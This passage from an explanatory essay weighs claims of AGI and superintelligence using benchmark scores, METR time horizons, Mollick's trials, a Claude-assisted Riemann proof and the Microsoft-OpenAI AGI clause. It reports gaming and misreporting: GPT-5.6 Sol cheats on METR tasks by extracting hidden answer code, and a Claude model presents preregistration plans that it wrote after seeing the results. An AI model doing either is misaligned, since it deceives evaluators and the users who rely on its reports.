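| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

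ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes it suitable for comparing models. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. But knowing what to write down is also a useful ability, and ARC Prize can reply that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. It expects a future AGI to succeed under those conditions.

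The choice of human baseline also affects the comparison. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. But the baseline excludes everyone who gave up, and half of those who finished needed more actions than the median. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% may therefore be better than an average person's result, although it comes from a different set of games.

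ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI. It acknowledges that Astra has reached human parity on that measure, but still does not call Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike tasks such as calming an angry customer or deciding which research project to drop. Astra's result removes one reason for saying that AI is not general, but others may remain.

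### Success rates and cheating

The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measures something closer to ordinary work. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in the spring of 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at an 80% rate. If AGI required a system to do a full day's work on its own, Mythos would qualify only if a 50% success rate were enough.

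Few employers would accept even an 80% success rate for payroll or surgery. METR's curve is logistic, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. Between 3 and 16 hours, about 2.4 doublings, the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%), or by about 44% per doubling. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, Mythos would reach 95% success only on tasks under half an hour, and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. These are rough extrapolations, especially as 16 hours is a minimum, but they show how a model can have a 50% horizon of two working days and still need checking on a task that takes a person ten minutes.

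GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how the testers treated cheating. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task prohibited. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
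|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

How evaluators score doubtful attempts can change the result a great deal, as with the uncertain outcomes that OpenAI left out of its agents' success rates. Tasks of a given length may fall within a model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success.

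The usual rule seems right for judging whether a model does the work, because a customer who asks for a working program gets nothing from one that passes the test only by cheating. The rule can underestimate capability, though, since a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts is no better, because this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

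### Emerging or competent

In their September 2025 edition, Morris and colleagues still placed the best general systems at the Emerging level. In early 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, the writer Benjamin Todd agreed in *Do we already have AGI?* that no system had reached the Competent level. He accepted that AI had reached expert level at programming tasks of several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. But he thought almost anyone was better at visual navigation, dealing with swindlers, learning from more than about a week of experience, and managing a job that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

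Some of the examples on Todd's list are already out of date. He gave Pokémon as an example of a long game that the best models could not yet beat, but in July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Astra's scores on computer use also make simple web navigation a weak example. Long projects and dishonest customers are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's launch results include no comparable tests. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This may help it learn on the job, but it does not show that Astra learns as an employee does.

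Astra is therefore at Emerging if the weakest task decides the level. If "most" tasks means something like 60%, Competent is a defensible rating.

Todd also thought that AI clearly failed OpenAI's definition. He took it to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's requirement of "most" valuable work. He rejected the argument that models were already intelligent enough and only lacked the right software around them, replying that nobody would have AGI until somebody built that software. Developers had built such software by September, at least for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

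Todd defends the human level as a threshold because he expects the consequences of AI to change there. An AI that can do only some of a person's work makes people more productive, as other tools do. One that can do nearly all of it would be more like adding workers, and could speed up research and economic growth. He worries that declaring AGI too early will lead people to underestimate its effects.

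Forrester, a research and advisory firm, calls Astra a "competent" AGI, but it uses the term differently. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, starting with competent AGI. Astra wrote new tools for itself and learned within a session, but didn't retain what it learned. Forrester judged Astra "barely competent", with collaboration as its weakest point.

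Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down a year in advance, but its first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain, under close supervision. A specialist program that needs constant watching could meet that standard, so the stage omits both the generality and the autonomy in Forrester's own definition. Forrester's best example of tool-building is the set of software libraries that Astra wrote in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. ARC Prize warns that this result is not comparable with the human tests, because the people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad.

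### Jagged ability in Claude Fable 5.2

By November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, before its public launch and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledged, most actual jobs. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

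Some of the work was excellent. Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he knew, nobody had published instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt.

Mollick also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. The model read public agendas from 201 governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped before any customers paid, so the experiment tested planning a business,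 not running one. The model estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

The weaknesses were clearer in a website about a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When the model explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings that didn't account for what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

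The most serious failure came in a research project. Mollick asked the model to find an unsolved problem, preregister its methods (publicly commit to them before seeing the results), analyse the data and write a paper. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was clever and the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the model never preregistered the study, and it wrote some of the plans after it had seen earlier results. The paper was 182 pages long because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis, without cutting anything.

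A preregistration plan written after the results is harder to spot than a dull website, because it looks much like one written before. Preregistration exists to stop researchers from choosing their methods to suit their findings, so a late plan undermines the paper's evidence even if every calculation is right. Mollick spent less than an hour on a project that he thought would have taken people months, but nobody has fully checked the results.

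These were one expert's trials, without a comparison group or a fixed scoring rule, so they can't establish a percentile. They do show that this model's main weakness was poor judgement about its own work, which Morris and colleagues would class as a metacognitive weakness, whereas earlier models lost points for simple errors and invented facts. How much this matters depends on the definition. Human experts also rely on editors and reviewers, so a model that needs a few corrections could still meet Mollick's definition. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, and a model that relies on someone else to notice its mistakes is a poor fit for that.

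## The threshold for superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly over which tasks an AI has to do better than people and which people it has to outperform. In the month when Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived. Under some definitions, AI could pass the threshold for superintelligence before the one for AGI. For example, a system that far exceeds everyone at mathematics but does badly at preregistering a study is superintelligent if mathematics is enough, but otherwise it may not even be general.

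### Better at what, and better than whom

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would therefore have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any engineer could. Its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could also start the explosion, so the argument doesn't require a machine that meets his full definition.

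In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because of the word "virtually", a machine could fall short in a few domains and still qualify. Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything existing today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with a gap somewhat like that between people and chimpanzees.

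At the top level of the scale by Morris and colleagues, a general system outperforms everyone at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Any margin is enough, whereas Good and Bostrom both required a large one. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also sets a large margin. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Mint's *Superintelligence is AI's next frontier* requires AI to exceed "human-level performance at all tasks". Taken literally, this includes physical tasks such as repairing a boiler, but AI would only have to do them better than an ordinary person.

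Donovan (2025) complained in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that it is not clear how anyone would measure a superintelligence. This is a problem especially for a ban, because regulators would have to recognise a superintelligence while a company was still building it.

Three test cases show the differences. The first is a chess engine that no human can beat. The second is a copy of an average person's mind, running on a computer at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, which gives it about 190 years of thinking time per week. The third is a company with 100,000 employees that can design an airliner, although no employee could do so alone.

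| Definition | Chess engine | Fast copy of an average person | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No: one activity | Doubtful: extra time may not make up for talent | No: not a machine |
| Bostrom | No: one domain | Yes, on the wording of the speed form | No: it does not far exceed existing organisations |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Superhuman, but narrow | Doubtful on tasks where speed matters little | Not an AI system |
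| Statement on Superintelligence | No: one task | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not AI; its advantage over "all humans" depends on whether they work separately or together |

The fast copy is the hardest case. It would outperform everyone at tasks that require only patience, such as reading every tax ruling since 1950. It could also fit two lifetimes of mathematical study into a week. But nobody knows whether an average person would come up with general relativity, even after two lifetimes of study. If not, the copy would meet Bostrom's description of a speed superintelligence without exceeding the best human thinkers in every domain.

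The threshold for superintelligence depends on whether AI is compared with individuals or organisations. In a 1998 essay, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, partly because they are bad at some things any person can do, such as holding a conversation in real time. Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the standard for AI to beat. An AI that outperformed every individual lawyer, engineer and accountant might still fall short of a firm that employs thousands of them.

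### What computers have checked

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread, in 1859. It is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

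If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far wrong. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at one million is less than about 550. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so only a proof could settle it.

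On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, but no conventional paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports 175,187 files.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and people have to confirm that this statement is the real problem. In this case, the statement was written before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of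 the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their verdict on 21 November. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which applies four criteria from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
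2. Alpöge's library compiled without errors. Dozens of people reported this, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools found that the theorem in the library was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. They declared "full confidence" in the result. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs.

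The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalised version for a wider family of functions, which International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes from what the two communities certified. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that some complete re-checks were still running on 22 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since repeated the checks and found no errors. A claimed refutation spread widely online, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, found that experts thought everything had held up.

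### What people do not yet understand

Alpöge admits he has not mastered the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and he warns in a footnote that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, says no human fully understands the proof yet. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot explain why.

Many mathematicians think the point of a proof is the explanation it gives. Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the result and compared it to strip-mining. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's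 *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the result to flying to the top of Everest by helicopter, which is a great achievement but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

Cheng's helicopter comparison counts against the proof if mathematics means understanding. It doesn't help much against a claim of superintelligence, because the usual definitions depend on what a system can do, and Claude did prove the theorem. Still, proving theorems and explaining them are separate tasks, and so far Claude has shown extraordinary ability only at proving this theorem. People may still find good ideas in the code. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, found mostly familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, but that his first impression of this proof was that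 it was completely different.

In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had drawn up the rules "in a pre-AI era". The rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is not evidence against the proof.

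### What Alpöge contributed

Nearly everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and did not make him available for interviews. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic went public. Such motives don't affect whether a proof passes a checker like Lean, but there is no similar tool for verifying an account of a collaboration.

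*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he set the direction. He had been trying to combine two very different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler version of the problem, and he guided the work to a situation that resembled it. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he says.

He gives one technical example. Mathematicians have already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves in finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov's proof method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each point on the curve. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at every point, there can be no more than 100 points. This method is hard to apply to the original hypothesis because identifying repeated zeros involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

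Claude proposed imitating the repeats with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. It suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge thought this would make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with OpenAI's announcement of a related result from one of its own models, so he and Claude had a recent advance to build on. Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He described the pair as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

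An earlier attempt gives some idea of how Claude performs without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when someone asked it to, though it found a new result about the zeta function along the way. This is only weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance was necessary, because OpenAI's October result did not yet exist and the model may have improved since. For November's proof, he used an internal version of Claude that the public cannot try.

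On Epoch AI's automation scale, the project seems to have started around AL3, where the AI does large parts under close direction, and moved towards AL4, where the AI leads. Alpöge's contribution was probably small in lines of code, but it may still have been decisive because someone had to choose an approach that worked.

### The case that superintelligence is here

On 21 November Musk described the proof as "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. The next day he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. The singularity is a hypothetical time when AI far surpasses people and technology speeds up beyond their control. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk did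 not name the model he had in mind or give specific evidence. His claim needs two premises:

1. AI has done something that the best human minds failed to do for 167 years.
2. One achievement of that size is enough for superintelligence.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote a longer and more careful argument on 22 November. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, and Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quote enough of it to reconstruct the steps:

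1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis took more intellectual power than anything else people have achieved.
2. The hardest problems in nearly every other field, AI research included, take less.
3. AI is therefore intelligent enough to surpass people in those fields, and lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".
4. Developers can fill these gaps, as they have largely done in programming since December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to ace a hard competition for high-school mathematicians.
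5. AI will therefore automate its own improvement and vastly outperform the best people in nearly every field.

Wang meant this mainly as a warning. He thought people would struggle to control AI that improved itself without limits, and he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Meta could benefit if its competitors slowed down, because its best model, Hindustan Times points out, trails theirs, but his argument should be judged on its premises.

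Wang and Musk agree less than the headlines suggested. Good, Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence all define superintelligence by performance. If AI still lacks the know-how to surpass people in medicine, as Wang says, it does not yet meet that definition. On his premises, superintelligence is still to come and Musk's claim is premature.

LeCun replied to Musk on the same day. His post, which NDTV prints in full, contains roughly this argument:

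1. A superintelligence could learn ordinary skills at least as easily as people do.
2. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.
3. AI developers have billions of hours of driving data but no Level 5 car, and their robots cannot come close to an eight-year-old, let alone a cat.
4. So if this is superintelligence, it is "a rather strange kind".

LeCun had used this test before. In April 2024, also in reply to Musk, he said that AI smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*.

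### Does mathematical ability carry over?

Wang ranks problems by how hard they are for people. For his argument to work, problems that people find easier must also be easier for AI, and often they are not. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is harder for most people than telling whether a friend is upset, but a calculator can do only the multiplication.

Mathematics also has an unusual advantage, because software such as Lean can reject a bad proof at once. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid argument for a step. After 5,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can identify it. In medicine, an AI might also produce 5,000 treatments of which about five worked, but doctors could not try them all on patients to find those five. Reliable checking lets a system make many mistakes on the way to a proof, though Claude must also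 have had good ideas, since blind search would never get through 17 million lines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes much of AI research, and he regards the proof as an alarming sign. He compares it to a company announcing that it has a huge stock of uranium that is partly enriched but not yet weapons-grade, and he does not claim that the dangerous stage has arrived.

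Wang's own precedents fit this narrower prediction, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works and hackers soon know whether they have broken in. Progress in those fields after 2024 gives much less reason to expect similar progress in teaching or diplomacy, where success takes years to judge and people disagree about what it is. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Mollick's experience in November is consistent with this, although he was using a different version of Claude.

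AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A researcher can quickly measure whether a change makes a training run more efficient, but not whether the finished model will behave well with millions of users. In August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, under supervision. The proof is a reason to expect that share to rise, perhaps quickly. It does not show that AI can run the whole process, because choosing what to work on may be the hard part, and Alpöge did much of that in the Riemann project.

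"Plumbing and experimentation" may also take longer than Wang's phrase suggests. He wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb a "homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis, but building it took about three years and more than 100,000 workers, mostly because the United States had to build whole industries to produce uranium and plutonium.

### Bodies, roads and teenagers

Most definitions of superintelligence concern intellectual or cognitive tasks, so LeCun's points about robots and cats do not bear directly on them. Good referred to intellectual activities, Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence refer to cognitive ones, and Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks. By those standards, a system could be superintelligent without being able to pick up a cup. Physical clumsiness would disqualify a system only under a definition that covers "all tasks", such as Mint's.

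LeCun has a better version of the point. When he talked about cats in February, he meant "basic physical understanding" as well as control, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. This understanding is cognitive, since a paralysed person still knows that a glass will fall if someone pushes it off a table. Tests of it should ask AI to predict and plan, because a robot may fail a physical task only because its fingers work badly.

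Driving is a stronger example than robots or cats because the physical part is trivial, and the hard part, watching the road and responding to it, sounds like a cognitive task.

LeCun's question about Level 5 was about breadth of driving ability. One user told him that Level 5 was irrelevant because "superhuman self driving cars" were already carrying customers. The user was partly right, since the taxis' injury record is far better than the average driver's. But a driverless taxi stays in the area its company has prepared, while a teenager who learned to drive in Leeds can also drive in Lisbon. Level 5 requires only what a typical driver can manage, so it is a reasonable requirement for a superintelligence.

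Another flaw in the test is that it judges the new AI by cars that engineers developed with older systems. Claude does not drive the taxis, and nobody has published a trial in which the model behind the proof tried to learn to drive. A fairer test, based on Good's argument, would be whether the new AI could design a car that reaches Level 5. Even a brilliant engineer would need time to build and test one, and LeCun posted his objection two days after the proof came out. If AI still cannot do it in several years, with money and test tracks available, the objection will be much stronger.

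The 20-hour figure is low. California requires 50 hours of supervised practice from anyone under 18 before the driving test. American teenagers have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as adults. Another user objected that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. That is about 100,000 waking hours of watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do next.

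LeCun's figures partly support this objection. He estimated in February that a child takes in about 10^14 bytes of visual information in four years, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. At that rate, a 17-year-old has taken in over four times as much as a four-year-old. But if developers have billions of hours of driving data, they have at least 10,000 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake, and all of those hours are of driving. People still seem to learn to drive from much less experience, even if we count their childhood.

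How much that matters depends on whether intelligence means learning efficiently or performing well. LeCun takes the first view, which is close to Chollet's. In May he shared a saying adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). The view is reasonable, but it makes the Riemann proof harder for him to dismiss, since nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis, so Claude could not have memorised the answer. He could reply, correctly, that Claude had absorbed far more mathematics than any person could read. A measure of learning efficiency would have to account for both facts.

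### Which definitions the proof bears on

The proof hardly affects whether any system meets the broadest definitions. Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, and the Statement on Superintelligence required it in essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that produces a major result in one of them must still be tested on the others, including other mathematical tasks such as exposition. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is a little looser, but one domain is still not enough. His book describes an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but he uses the hypothesis as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, not as a test for superintelligence.

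Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on skill at designing machines, not on skill at everything, so the proof makes it somewhat more plausible to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics. The proof is also somewhat relevant to the standard that Genewein and colleagues proposed, since one mathematician and an AI model took six weeks to solve a problem that an entire profession had failed to solve.

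This achievement is most clearly relevant to the narrow version of the top level defined by Morris and colleagues, in which a system outperforms everyone at a particular kind of task. Even there, it doesn't settle how to rate Claude, because Alpöge and Claude achieved it together, and rating Claude alone would require a trial without an expert directing it.

The other complication is that a human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not ready to submit. If it is correct, one person could prove the hypothesis unaided, and Alpöge and Claude did so about 100 times as fast. Their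 proof would then be better evidence for the speed form of superintelligence than for the quality form.

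## Thresholds written into contracts, bets and forecasts

Musk could announce that superintelligence had arrived without defining it, because no payment or verdict depended on whether he was right. But people who sign a contract or place a bet have to agree beforehand on what will count and who will decide. They can choose a criterion that anyone can check, such as a sum of money or an exam score, but it may measure the wrong thing. Or they can describe what they really mean, but then they need a judge both sides trust. Microsoft and OpenAI tried both methods and eventually removed the threshold from their contract.

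### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The licence would not cover AGI itself. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and this arrangement let it raise money without promising an investor AGI, potentially its most valuable technology.

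The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter has almost the same definition, but the contract's singular "system" rules out a collection of narrow programs that each do one job.

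Under an OpenAI rule quoted in Fortune (2024), the company's own board "determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences exclude any such system. Microsoft was therefore relying on the judgment of a company that stood to gain from declaring AGI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a later agreement, which dated from 2023 and which the companies had not disclosed, set a profit threshold for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The report, which Willison quotes, was based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors.

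Profits are much easier to measure than an AI's ability in every profession, but they are poor evidence of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising. An AI that could do every office job might earn very little if five competitors sold equally good systems at cost. Because the threshold was being "able to generate" the profits, OpenAI would not have had to earn them first. Someone would have had to forecast them instead, and the two companies could easily have disagreed about the forecast. The profit threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their access until OpenAI could pay them what they were due.

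### From an expert panel to a fixed term

In a joint statement on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on such a declaration, as Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Six months later, the companies replaced the remaining terms that a declaration would trigger.

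| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except those Microsoft needs for its products |
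| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the 2025 terms, a lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of what it earned from its products, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). If those products brought in $60 billion a year, each year without a verdict would be worth $12 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore want a faster decision than Microsoft would.

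*OpenAI has an AGI problem* welcomed the idea of a panel, since a declaration could move financial markets, but asked who would choose the experts. The joint statement did not name any members or explain how they would vote. Even impartial experts who agreed about everything the AI could do could have voted differently, because the contract, like the charter, doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, wages or tasks.

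The heads of both companies had expressed doubts about the term. The Decoder points out that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a deal that depended on the term. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been dismissive of companies that claim AGI milestones for themselves.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they still didn't publish the definition. On 27 April, Microsoft announced an amended agreement in a statement that doesn't mention AGI and says the revenue share will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Irish Times also reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper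 that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

Fear of an AGI declaration was one reason for the change, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft worried that the plan would break its contract with OpenAI.

With a fixed end date of 2032, no expert panel has to decide when Microsoft's licence ends, but the date doesn't serve the original clause's purpose. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for at least four more years. Because of the change, Brockman's statement in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI put none of Microsoft's rights at risk. His remark alone would not have triggered anything under the earlier terms either, but Microsoft's lawyers would have had good reason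 to ask whether a formal declaration was coming.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In his first complaint against the company, in 2024, he asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", as quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. He also wanted the court to rule that GPT-4 was therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

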